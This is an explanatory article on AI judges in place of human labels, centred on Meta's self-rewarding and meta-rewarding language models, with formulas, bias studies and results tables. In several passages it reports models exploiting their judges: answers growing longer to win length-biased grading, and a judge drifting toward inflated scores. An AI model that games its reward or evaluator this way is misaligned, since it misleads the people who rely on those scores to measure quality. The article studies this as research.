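# Meta's self-rewarding language models and the case for AI judges in place of human labels

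## Why human labels were called a bottleneck, and how AI judges were first tested

An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade text, usually another model's writing. It scores an answer or picks the better of two. The practice is commonly called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). In 2023 AI judges began to replace the people who rated chatbots in tests. In 2024 researchers at Meta also used them in training, where their verdicts replaced human preferences in deciding what a model learned to write. Most of the Meta work comes from a group around Jason Weston, and it rests on the claim that human preference data limits how good models can become. The researchers who build on it share methods and arguments, but they are not an organised group and disagree on how far AI judges should replace people.

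### How human preferences train a chatbot

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model only continues the text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers and then on human preferences. The standard method for the second step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

RLHF begins with comparisons. The model writes two answers to one prompt and a rater marks the better one. The result is a preference pair: one chosen answer and one rejected answer to the same prompt. From many such pairs developers train a reward model. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, describe it as typically a language model with a single score in place of its text output. In the usual formulation, if the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that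 a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A response has a 50% chance of being preferred when the two scores are equal, and about an 88% chance when it leads by two points. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The chatbot then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring answers. No person reads these answers, and the reward model normally stays fixed. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs. With either method, what the chatbot learns about quality at this stage ultimately comes from the raters' comparisons.

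### Three complaints, two of them about money

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) argues that human labels are slow and expensive to collect, especially in coding and mathematics, where raters must be experts. This makes it hard to extend the method to new tasks or criteria. The paper also argues that labels become outdated as models improve, because stronger models no longer write answers like the ones raters compared. A reward model trained to tell poor answers from mediocre ones then has to tell good answers from very good ones.

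Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) make the third complaint in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They posit that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback, and warn that human ability may limit how good a reward model trained on human preferences can become. They add that a frozen reward model cannot improve while the chatbot does. They therefore had one model both write responses and judge them, so that the two skills could improve together.

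A company with a large enough budget could solve the problems of cost and staleness by hiring more experts, and hiring them again for every new model. More money would not raise the ceiling, because a company can't buy labels that nobody is able to give. A cheap AI judge that copies human verdicts well therefore addresses cost and staleness but doesn't raise the ceiling.

The ceiling is also somewhat higher than Yuan and colleagues' phrase "human performance level" might suggest. People can often recognise a better answer that they could not have written, so a model trained on their comparisons can end up writing better than they do. The limit is people's ability to tell which answer is better. The argument that human labels are a bottleneck therefore applies fully when, for example, raters compare two long proofs and none of them finds the error hidden in one.

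### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

The year before, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) had examined whether a language model can reproduce human verdicts, with the aim of testing chatbots. The researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, had noticed that standard tests barely reflected what users liked. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the base model LLaMA-13B scored 47 and Vicuna-13B, an assistant built from it, scored 52. When GPT-4 graded open-ended answers from the same two models out of 10, LLaMA-13B got 2.6 and Vicuna-13B got 6.4.

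The researchers built two sources of human verdicts, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, reasoning, maths and coding. Every question has a follow-up. In one example, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor puts a question to two anonymous models, votes for the better answer and only then learns the models' names. It gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month.

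An AI judge could do its work in three ways:

- **Pairwise comparison.** The judge sees a question and two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models.
- **Single-answer grading.** The judge gives one answer a score from 1 to 10. This scales better, but it can miss small differences, and scores may shift when the judge model changes.
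- **Reference-guided grading.** The judge also sees a reference solution, which helps with questions that have a right answer.

The pairwise prompt told the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to write a short explanation before its verdict. It also told the judge to ignore the order and the length of the answers. (The judges often did not, as the tests below show.)

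For the main comparison, 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On the opening questions, without ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human in 85% of cases, and two humans agreed with each other in 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. On the follow-up questions, they were 85% and 82% without ties, and 66% and 67% with ties. On Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with humans in 87% of cases without ties and 64% with ties.

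The famous 85% figure excludes ties, and a verdict counted as a tie if it changed when the two answers swapped places. The figure therefore leaves out cases that were decided by the order of the answers, and it covers only 859 of 1,343 votes. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 is a better judge than a person, even though humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, while a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people. It is fairer to compare GPT-4 with the majority vote of the humans, which agreed with individual humans in 90% of cases when ties were excluded and 81% when they were included. GPT-4 was 5 points lower without ties and 15 points lower with them. Its agreement with humans also depended on how unequal the two models being compared were, ranging from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly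 100% for very unequal ones.

Further evidence in GPT-4's favor came from cases where a rater disagreed with it. When the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's explanation, raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. These figures don't show whether GPT-4 had seen something the raters had missed or whether a fluent explanation had persuaded them.

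### What went wrong with the judges of 2023

Zheng and colleagues also tested the judges for position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it stands in the prompt. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice and showed the judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the changed verdicts favoured the first answer shown. This was a hard test, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. When the answers came from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, GPT-4's verdicts were consistent in 98.8% of cases. Position therefore matters most when the answers are close in quality. That is awkward for training, where the candidates often come from the same model.

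Length bias is a tendency to favour longer answers whatever their quality. To test for it, the researchers took 23 answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase the list items without adding information, and put the rephrased items in front of the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 did so in 2 (8.7%).

On ten maths questions, each judged with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, although it could solve such problems on its own. One question asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The two answers were $115 and $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and judged the second answer correct. When asked the question separately, it gave the correct total, $280, so the error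 came from seeing the wrong answer in the prompt.

Each fault had a partial remedy. Against position bias, the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won twice. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive and brought GPT-4 no closer to the human votes. For maths, telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before judging cut failures from 14 to 6 in 20, though in many cases it still copied mistakes from the answers it was judging. Having GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call, without seeing the answers, and then giving it that solution as a reference cut failures to 3 in 20. Because GPT-4 wrote the reference itself, this method provides no ground truth (a check that does not depend on the judge's opinion) and can help only where the judge can solve the problem.

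In 2023, Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation the gold standard and proposed using AI judges as a fast approximation to it, alongside existing benchmarks. They expected the approximation to be good partly because models like GPT-4 had been trained with RLHF, and so had already learned their preferences from human labels. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues went further and used such a judge as the reward in training, though Anthropic's Constitutional AI had used AI feedback in training as early as December 2022. The 2023 results already included a sign of what could go wrong. Training a small LLaMA model on only 3,000 selected conversations more than doubled the score GPT-4 gave it, from 2.7 to 6.0, but raised its MMLU score by about two points. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a little data can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 prefers.

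### How much of this is still true

All of those numbers describe models from 2023, and some are now out of date. Lukassen and colleagues ran the same bias tests on two older judges and on five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. A judge may also change its verdict when given the identical prompt twice, so they subtracted those chance changes. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 each cue changed, beyond chance.

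| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |

These five judges now show almost no position bias, and their length bias has reversed, so they score a good answer lower when it is padded. Tone and citations affect their judgments more than they affected GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Some of this may be sound judgment, because the citations were fake and the emotional rewrites may also have been less clear.

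Other judges do less well. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on MT-Bench with built-in reasoning switched off, and measured the gap between the first position's share of wins and one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Length had almost no effect on any of them. The missing reasoning may explain part of the spread. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which studied language models in general, found the bias worst in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and nearly absent when models reason at length first. The task also matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 0.041 on MT-Bench, but when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on the order in 908 cases, and in 794 of them it picked whichever summary came second.

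AI judges also contradict themselves when the judging method changes. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B's scores for single answers conflicted with its pairwise verdicts in 23% of cases. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) still treats such contradictions, along with position and length bias, as unsolved, and trains a special judge to reduce them.

AI judges' agreement with humans has hardly changed since 2023. The best of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested matched the human votes on MT-Bench in 85% of cases without ties, the same as GPT-4 in 2023. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, GPT-4o scored 67% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96%. This clear improvement did not show up in agreement with human votes, which is decent evidence that human preference labels have a ceiling, at least when they are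 used to evaluate judges.

The complaint that human labels cost too much has become stronger. Zheng and colleagues paid their raters about a dollar a question, while Lukassen and colleagues paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand verdicts for their five AI judges in 2026.

Self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own answers, remains the most disputed fault of AI judges. In 2023 GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models, and Zheng and colleagues could not settle the matter. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that later studies confused self-preference with ordinary error, because a judge that failed a question will often misjudge the answers to it, whoever wrote them. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong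 answer and compared the votes. About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance, though some bias remained. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of written prose. Self-preference vanished when the judges were not told who had made the selection, and labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score.

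However, the newest study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), found that all eight current models it tested favoured their own answers. The models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. The study compared each answer's rank from its own model with its average rank from the seven others, to cancel out the quality of the answer. Models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher on average, and revealing the names made the effect slightly smaller. This need not mean that a model recognises its own prose. A model that has a fact about a drug wrong will repeat the mistake in its answer and miss it when judging, while judges without the mistake mark the answer down. Swapping the order of the answers or hiding which model wrote them does not prevent this.

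## A model that trains on its own judgments

In the self-rewarding method that Yuan and colleagues published in January 2024, the model being trained also judges its own responses, so each round of training changes both how it writes and how it judges.

In Anthropic's earlier Constitutional AI, the AI feedback was used to train a separate reward model, which stayed fixed while the chatbot learned from it. Weston's own group published a closer forerunner a month before the self-rewarding paper, *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023). It took a small Llama model that had already learned from human preferences and had it write four answers to each new prompt. An external reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst became a new preference pair for a second round of DPO. This "iterative DPO" won 53.6% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, up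 from 50.2% with a single round. But the reward model was trained on human preferences and never changed. Yuan and colleagues kept the loop but had the model score its own answers.

### One round of the loop

Meta's researchers started with Llama 2 70B, an open model the company had released in 2023, and fine-tuned it on two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote and ranked answers to prompts. The first set held 3,200 prompts with top-ranked human answers. The second held 1,630 examples of judging, each with an answer, a short justification and a score. Open Assistant contains rankings but no justifications, so they had a model write the justifications and kept only the judgments whose scores agreed with the human ranking.

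The training then went as follows:

1. A model writes a new prompt, imitating a handful of examples.
2. The model in training writes four different answers to it.
3. The same model scores each answer three times, and the three scores are averaged.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a preference pair. If all four tie, the prompt yields no pair.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

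The judging prompt contains a rubric with five points. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. It earns the fourth for being clear, comprehensive and in the style of an AI assistant, and the fifth for expert quality with nothing superfluous. The model justifies its score in up to 100 words, then gives the total.

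The model's agreement with people depended heavily on the wording of this rubric. Before any training on judging examples, the model put pairs of answers in the same order as people 65.1% of the time with the additive rubric, but only 26.6% of the time with an older prompt that described five grades to choose from. Without the judging examples, the model often broke the scoring format or gave almost everything a 4, and the first round produced only 541 usable pairs, compared with 3,964 with them.

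Here is an invented example. The prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the model scores its four answers like this:

| Answer | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 |
| B | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |
| C | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 |
| D | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 |

C becomes the chosen answer and D the rejected one. A and B drop out.

### What DPO does with the pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from RLHF. In RLHF the chatbot has to earn a high reward without drifting too far from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best possible solution to this problem has a convenient property: the reward of an answer can be read off from how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the reference model was. There is also a term that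 depends only on the prompt, but the formula for human preferences contains only the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels. This leaves a loss that involves no reward model at all. For one pair it is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

and training lowers its average over all pairs. The symbols are:

- **x** is the prompt, **y_w** the chosen ("winning") answer and **y_l** the rejected ("losing") one.
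- **π(y | x)** is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and **π_ref(y | x)** is the probability that the frozen reference model gives to it.
- **β** sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1.
- **σ** is the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), as in the reward model's formula. The logarithms are natural ones.

Suppose the log-probability ratio partway through training is +2 for answer C and −3 for answer D. The model is now about 7.4 times as likely to write C as the reference model was, and about a twentieth as likely to write D. The margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. It was 0.69 at the start, when both ratios were zero, and it would be 0.97 if the model had moved equally far in the wrong direction. Pairs that the model still has in the wrong order also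 produce larger updates.

The DPO loss takes the judge's ranking of each pair of responses as correct and does not use the scores behind it. A pair with average scores of 4.67 and 2.67 therefore counts the same as one with 4.33 and 4.00, even though one extra point in one of three judgments is enough to produce the smaller gap.

### The results on Llama 2 70B

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts and uses a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo to compare each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). Yuan and colleagues counted the seed training as the first iteration, so the model trained on its own judgments only twice.

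| | Iteration 1 (seed training) | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench: maths, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Mean answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

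In early 2024, the third model outscored Claude 2 (17.19%), Gemini Pro (16.85%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%). It also outscored Llama 2 Chat 70B (13.87%), which Meta had built from the same base model with over a million human annotations.

The second row of the table matters most for the argument about human labels. Unlike a frozen reward model, this judge improved, even though the loop gave it no further judging examples. But the two self-rewarding rounds added only three points to its agreement with people, after the 1,630 seed examples had raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%. This measure also can't show whether a judge is better than people, a limitation that applies to the newer judges on MT-Bench too.

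The model improved little at mathematics and reasoning, and its GSM8K score fell. Yuan and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the Open Assistant prompts, which contain few reasoning tasks.

### How much of it was length

The self-rewarding model's answers more than doubled in length over the three iterations, and the AlpacaEval judge is known to favor long answers. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. A one-line request for detail raised the June 2023 GPT-4's win rate by 7.4 points, from 15.8% to 23.2%, not far short of the self-rewarding model's gain of 10.5 points.

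GPT-4 did most of the other grading as well. The researchers did the human evaluation themselves, comparing answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written which. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided. They found that each iteration beat a baseline trained only on the 3,200 human answers by a wider margin than the last. This is some evidence of real improvement, but the sample is small, and the length of the answers could still have influenced the judges. Yuan and colleagues ran no safety evaluation, left the question of reward hacking open, and called their results preliminary.

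A later rerun suggests the length problem is serious. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) put Mistral-7B-Instruct through three self-rewarding rounds. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. After a statistical correction for length, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round and then fell to 24.0%. A weaker model, Mistral-7B with light fine-tuning, barely improved even on the raw win rate.

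Zhou and colleagues traced the trouble to the judge. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known labels, the weaker model's written judgments were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the stronger model's about 60%. They also compared the judgments with the reward implied by DPO, the log-probability ratio in the formula above. The two disagreed on about half of the pairs, even though the model had trained on its own judgments. When the researchers trained the two signals to agree, used only pairs on which they did, and added corrections for bias, the weaker model's length-corrected win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. A model that cannot judge reliably gains little from training on its own judgments, though Llama 2 70B, which is ten times the size of these models, probably judged better than they did.

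### The outside help that remained

"Self-rewarding" suggests a closed system, but a good deal came in from outside:

- People wrote the 3,200 answers in the seed data.
- Human rankings decided which 1,630 judging examples the model learned from.
- Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with extensive human feedback behind it, wrote the new prompts.
- Claude 2 helped to decide when each round of training should stop. Every 200 steps, it compared the latest version's answers with the previous version's on 253 prompts.
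- The researchers wrote the rubric and chose it over the alternatives.

The third item is easy to replace, since the self-rewarding models could write new prompts themselves in all 30 test cases. The use of Claude 2 is harder to dismiss, because another company's model helped determine which version went on to the next round. Such outside help isn't unusual in the field, and the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly counts methods with outside judges and teacher models as self-improvement. The experiment shows that a model can improve a lot with a few thousand human examples, but not that it can do without them.

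### Where the improvement can come from

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model cannot create information it does not already contain by training on its own output. If the loop were closed, it would therefore be unclear why the model should improve.

Huang and colleagues argue that a model can improve by training on its own judgments because it can contain knowledge that it seldom uses. Language models are often better at recognising a good answer than at writing one, just as checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving it. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of four and can identify which attempt succeeded, training on that attempt makes success more likely the next time. Huang and colleagues call this "sharpening". In one experiment, seven models wrote 50 answers to each question on six tasks, and the researchers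 kept the answer to which the model itself gave the highest probability. The chosen answers were often better than the model's ordinary output.

Sharpening can only select among answers the model already produces, so the model must sometimes produce a good one, and the judge must be able to recognize it. *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines a "generation-verification gap", which is roughly how much average quality improves when a model's own verdicts determine the weight of each of its answers. A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining errors are likely to be subtle.

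Yuan and colleagues similarly concluded that the method mainly helps models to "better utilize their existing knowledge", because most categories improved but mathematics and logical reasoning did not. That seems right, although some information did enter through the human rankings and Claude 2. The loop applied a standard of quality learned from 1,630 judging examples to almost 11,000 new pairs.

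If sharpening accounts for all of the improvement, the ceiling is set by what the model can recognise rather than by what human raters can. That ceiling could be higher, because the model is trained on far more text than any rater has read, but Yuan and colleagues did not test whether it is.

### A proof about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees for repeated self-rewarding. Their result is easy to overread, because the reward in their theory is not a written judgment. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives to the answer:

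r_t(y | x) = log π_t(y | x)

where π_t is the model at round t. An answer earns a high reward if the model was likely to write it anyway. There is no rubric and no justification.

The central quantity is κ, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that probability is always one half, κ is 2. If it is always one in a thousand, κ is 1,000. Fu and colleagues prove that a single round can fail when κ is large compared with the number of training examples, n, however clever the algorithm. Over T rounds, though, the part of their error bound that depends on the starting model shrinks in proportion to

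√κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)

where κ₀ is the starting value of κ and c is the lowest probability that the model gives to its top answer on any prompt in any round. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, for instance, √(nc) is 10, and each extra round divides this part by √11, or about 3.3. A poor start soon stops mattering. What remains is an error that falls as 1/√n.

But "error" here means that the final model lacks confidence in its own top answer. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia 60% of the time and Canberra 40%, rewarding it for probable answers pushes it towards naming Sydney every time, which is a success by the theorem's standard. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds build internal consistency and do not aim at any external preference. They defend the log-probability reward by citing experiments in which it beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. That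 can happen when a model's most likely answers are also its best, but the theorem doesn't establish when they are.

The proof therefore may not explain much about Llama 2 70B. Each additional word can only lower an answer's log-probability, so this reward, taken literally, favours short answers, but Yuan and colleagues' model learned to write long ones. Fu and colleagues also see their predicted pattern, fast early gains and then a plateau, in the 2024 results. But the AlpacaEval win rate rose almost as much in the second self-rewarding round (5.1 points) as in the first (5.4), and there was no third. Longer runs of related methods do level off. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 15-round run in which the training data stopped adding anything new at round 3 and accuracy peaked at round 4.

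*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states the general objection that a self-improving system needs a criterion that goes beyond reproducing its current outputs. Log-probability does not meet this requirement, but a written judgment can if the model uses information when judging that it fails to use when writing.

### Judging mathematics one step at a time

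The original method did worst in mathematics. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attributed this to the form of the judgment. A single score for a long solution is unreliable and doesn't show where the solution went wrong. In their tests, GPT-4o's agreement with people was only 0.32 when it scored whole solutions, but 0.88 when it compared two candidates for a single step.

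Their model therefore judges each step of a solution before writing the next. It writes six candidates for the step and compares them in pairs. The candidates with the most and fewest wins become a preference pair, and the model continues the solution from the winner. DPO then trains the model on these pairs of steps instead of pairs of whole answers. Zhang and colleagues ran three such rounds on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, an open model specialised in mathematics, and compared them with ordinary self-rewarding. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

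| Model and method | After seed training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole answers | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 7B, step by step | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72B, whole answers | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| 72B, step by step | 55.9% | 60.6% |

Step-by-step judging did better at both sizes, but the averages overstate its benefit. About four fifths of the larger model's gain comes from two small competition tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, where it solved three more problems out of 30 and five more out of 40. It gained only about one point on each of two much larger tests, GSM8K and MATH. The smaller model provides firmer evidence on MATH, where it gained 3.8 points with step-by-step judging and 1.2 without.

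This version also relied more on outside help. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, divided 28,889 seed solutions into steps and wrote the explanations for more than 4,000 judging examples. A separate reward model chose the pairs for those examples after being trained on PRM800K, a dataset of human labels for individual steps in mathematical solutions. After this preparation, three rounds of training on their own judgments made both models better at mathematics but not at judging it. The 72B model judged 95.6% of test comparisons correctly both before the first round and after the last, while the smaller model's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 92.2%.

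## Training the judge without human preference labels

The self-rewarding loop builds its training pairs only from answers, so it trains the model to write better answers, and any improvement in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, treats this as the method's main weakness. If the model's judging doesn't improve, its scores soon stop distinguishing better answers from worse ones, and the model may learn to write answers that exploit its mistakes as a judge.

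The researchers reran self-rewarding on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and the gains leveled off. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 4.5 points in the third round and by 0.6 in the fourth. The model's agreement with human rankings when acting as a judge fell from 63.2% before the loop to 61.5% after it. Agreement had risen by three points in Yuan and colleagues' much larger model, so the decline isn't inevitable, but nothing in the method prevents it.

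Meta's researchers have tried three ways to train the judge without human preference labels: having the model judge its own judgments, building pairs of answers in which one is deliberately worse, and rewarding the judge for correct verdicts.

### A judge for the judgments

Meta-Rewarding, published in July 2024, gives the model a third role. As well as writing answers and scoring them, it acts as a meta-judge: it reads two judgments of the same answer, together with the prompt and the rubric, and picks the more accurate one. One round goes like this:

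1. The model writes seven answers to a prompt and scores each of them eleven times.
2. The average scores determine a preference pair of answers, much as before.
3. A program picks out the answer whose eleven scores vary most, since that is where the judge is least certain.
4. The meta-judge compares the eleven judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders. This can take 110 comparisons for a single prompt.
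5. The results give each judgment an Elo score, and the judgments with the highest and lowest scores become a second preference pair.
6. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pair.

Elo scores come from chess, where they estimate players' strength from who beat whom. Here the method computes the scores that best fit the meta-judge's choices, using the same formula that reward models use for answers.

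To offset position bias, the researchers gave less weight to wins from the favoured position. If the judgment shown first wins 70% of the time, its wins count 0.3 and wins by the judgment shown second count 0.7. The meta-judge also favoured long judgments, so the researchers threw out pairs in which the winning judgment was too long.

### Length control

The other change, to the pairs of answers, is meant to stop answers from growing longer each round, as they had in the original loop. Meta-Rewarding treats answers with similar scores as equally good and chooses between them by length. A parameter ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, sets how similar the scores must be.

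Suppose the seven average scores run from 3.2 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.4. The top tier then starts at

(1 − 0.4) × 4.8 + 0.4 × 3.2 = 4.16

and the shortest answer scoring 4.16 or more becomes the chosen one. The bottom tier ends at 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.4 × 4.8 = 3.84, and the longest answer in it becomes the rejected one. With ρ at 0, the method goes back to picking the highest and lowest scores.

The researchers set ρ by hand, using 0 in the first round, 0.32 in the next two and 0.4 in the last. This kept the average answer length nearly steady, at 1,943 characters before the first round and 2,003 after the fourth.

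### How much the meta-judge added

The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. Both versions started from the same model, which scored 25.5%.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with length control | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| The same with a meta-judge | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Meta-Rewarding raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 22.9% to 39.4%. About 2.5 points of that gain came before the first round, when the researchers fine-tuned the model on judging examples derived from human rankings.

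The four-point lead over plain self-rewarding is harder to interpret. It was only 0.6 points after the third round and grew to four in the fourth, although the researchers had trained the judge only in the first two rounds. The two versions also used different settings of ρ, but that probably doesn't explain the lead, because raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 in the last round of plain self-rewarding changed its score by just 0.3 points. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, the meta-judge version scored 29.1% and plain self-rewarding 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points. The meta-judge seems to have helped, but it's unclear how much.

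The model also developed serious biases when comparing judgments. Before the first round of training, it preferred the judgment with the higher score 63.0% of the time; afterward, it did so 97.7% of the time. When two judgments gave the same score, it chose the one shown first in 87.8% of cases, up from 47.8%. Because judgments with higher scores usually won, the judge learned to score generously. Its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to tell a good answer from a better one. Its agreement with human rankings peaked at 66.6% after the second round, then fell back to 63.0%, about where it had started.

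The basic problem is that nothing outside the model determines which of two judgments is right. If the meta-judge favors high scores, the judge learns to favor them too, and a fourth role added to check the meta-judge would have the same problem. In *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey of such methods, Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) list shared model biases among the unsolved problems. They are more hopeful than the Meta result suggests, partly because other versions use several different models as meta-judges.

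### Answers that are worse by design

*Self-Taught Evaluators* came out a month after Meta-Rewarding. Wang and colleagues avoided needing a meta-judge by producing pairs of answers where they already knew which was better.

The researchers started with a question that a real person had put to a chatbot. Mixtral, a language model, wrote an ordinary answer to it, then changed the question into a closely related one with a different meaning and wrote a good answer to that. In an invented example, the original question asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the altered one asks about a cotton tablecloth. The second answer may be fluent, well organised and correct about cotton, but it's a poor answer to the question about wool, so no person needs to compare the two.

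The judge in training then evaluated each pair up to 15 times, writing out its reasoning before each verdict. Wang and colleagues kept one correct judgment per pair, dropped pairs without one, and fine-tuned the model on the kept judgments. The improved judge produced the judgments for the next round and could judge more of the pairs correctly.

Asking a model for a bad answer worked less well. After one round, the judge scored 80.7 on RewardBench with this method, compared with 83.8 with the altered questions. Perhaps deliberately bad answers are too easy to spot. The answer about cotton looks fine on its own, so the judge has to check it against the question to see that it is bad.

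RewardBench tests judges on about 3,000 pairs of answers in four categories. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score rose from 75.4 to 88.3 after five rounds of training without human preference labels. Training the same model on about 10,000 human-labelled examples from a dataset called HelpSteer2 gave 85.6 after one round and 87.0 at best. A conventional reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored slightly higher than both, at 88.8.

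| RewardBench category | Before training | Altered questions, five rounds | Human labels, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.6 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 58.9 | 84.2 | 70.0 |
| Safety | 69.2 | 91.5 | 88.8 |
| Reasoning | 78.5 | 81.0 | 86.7 |

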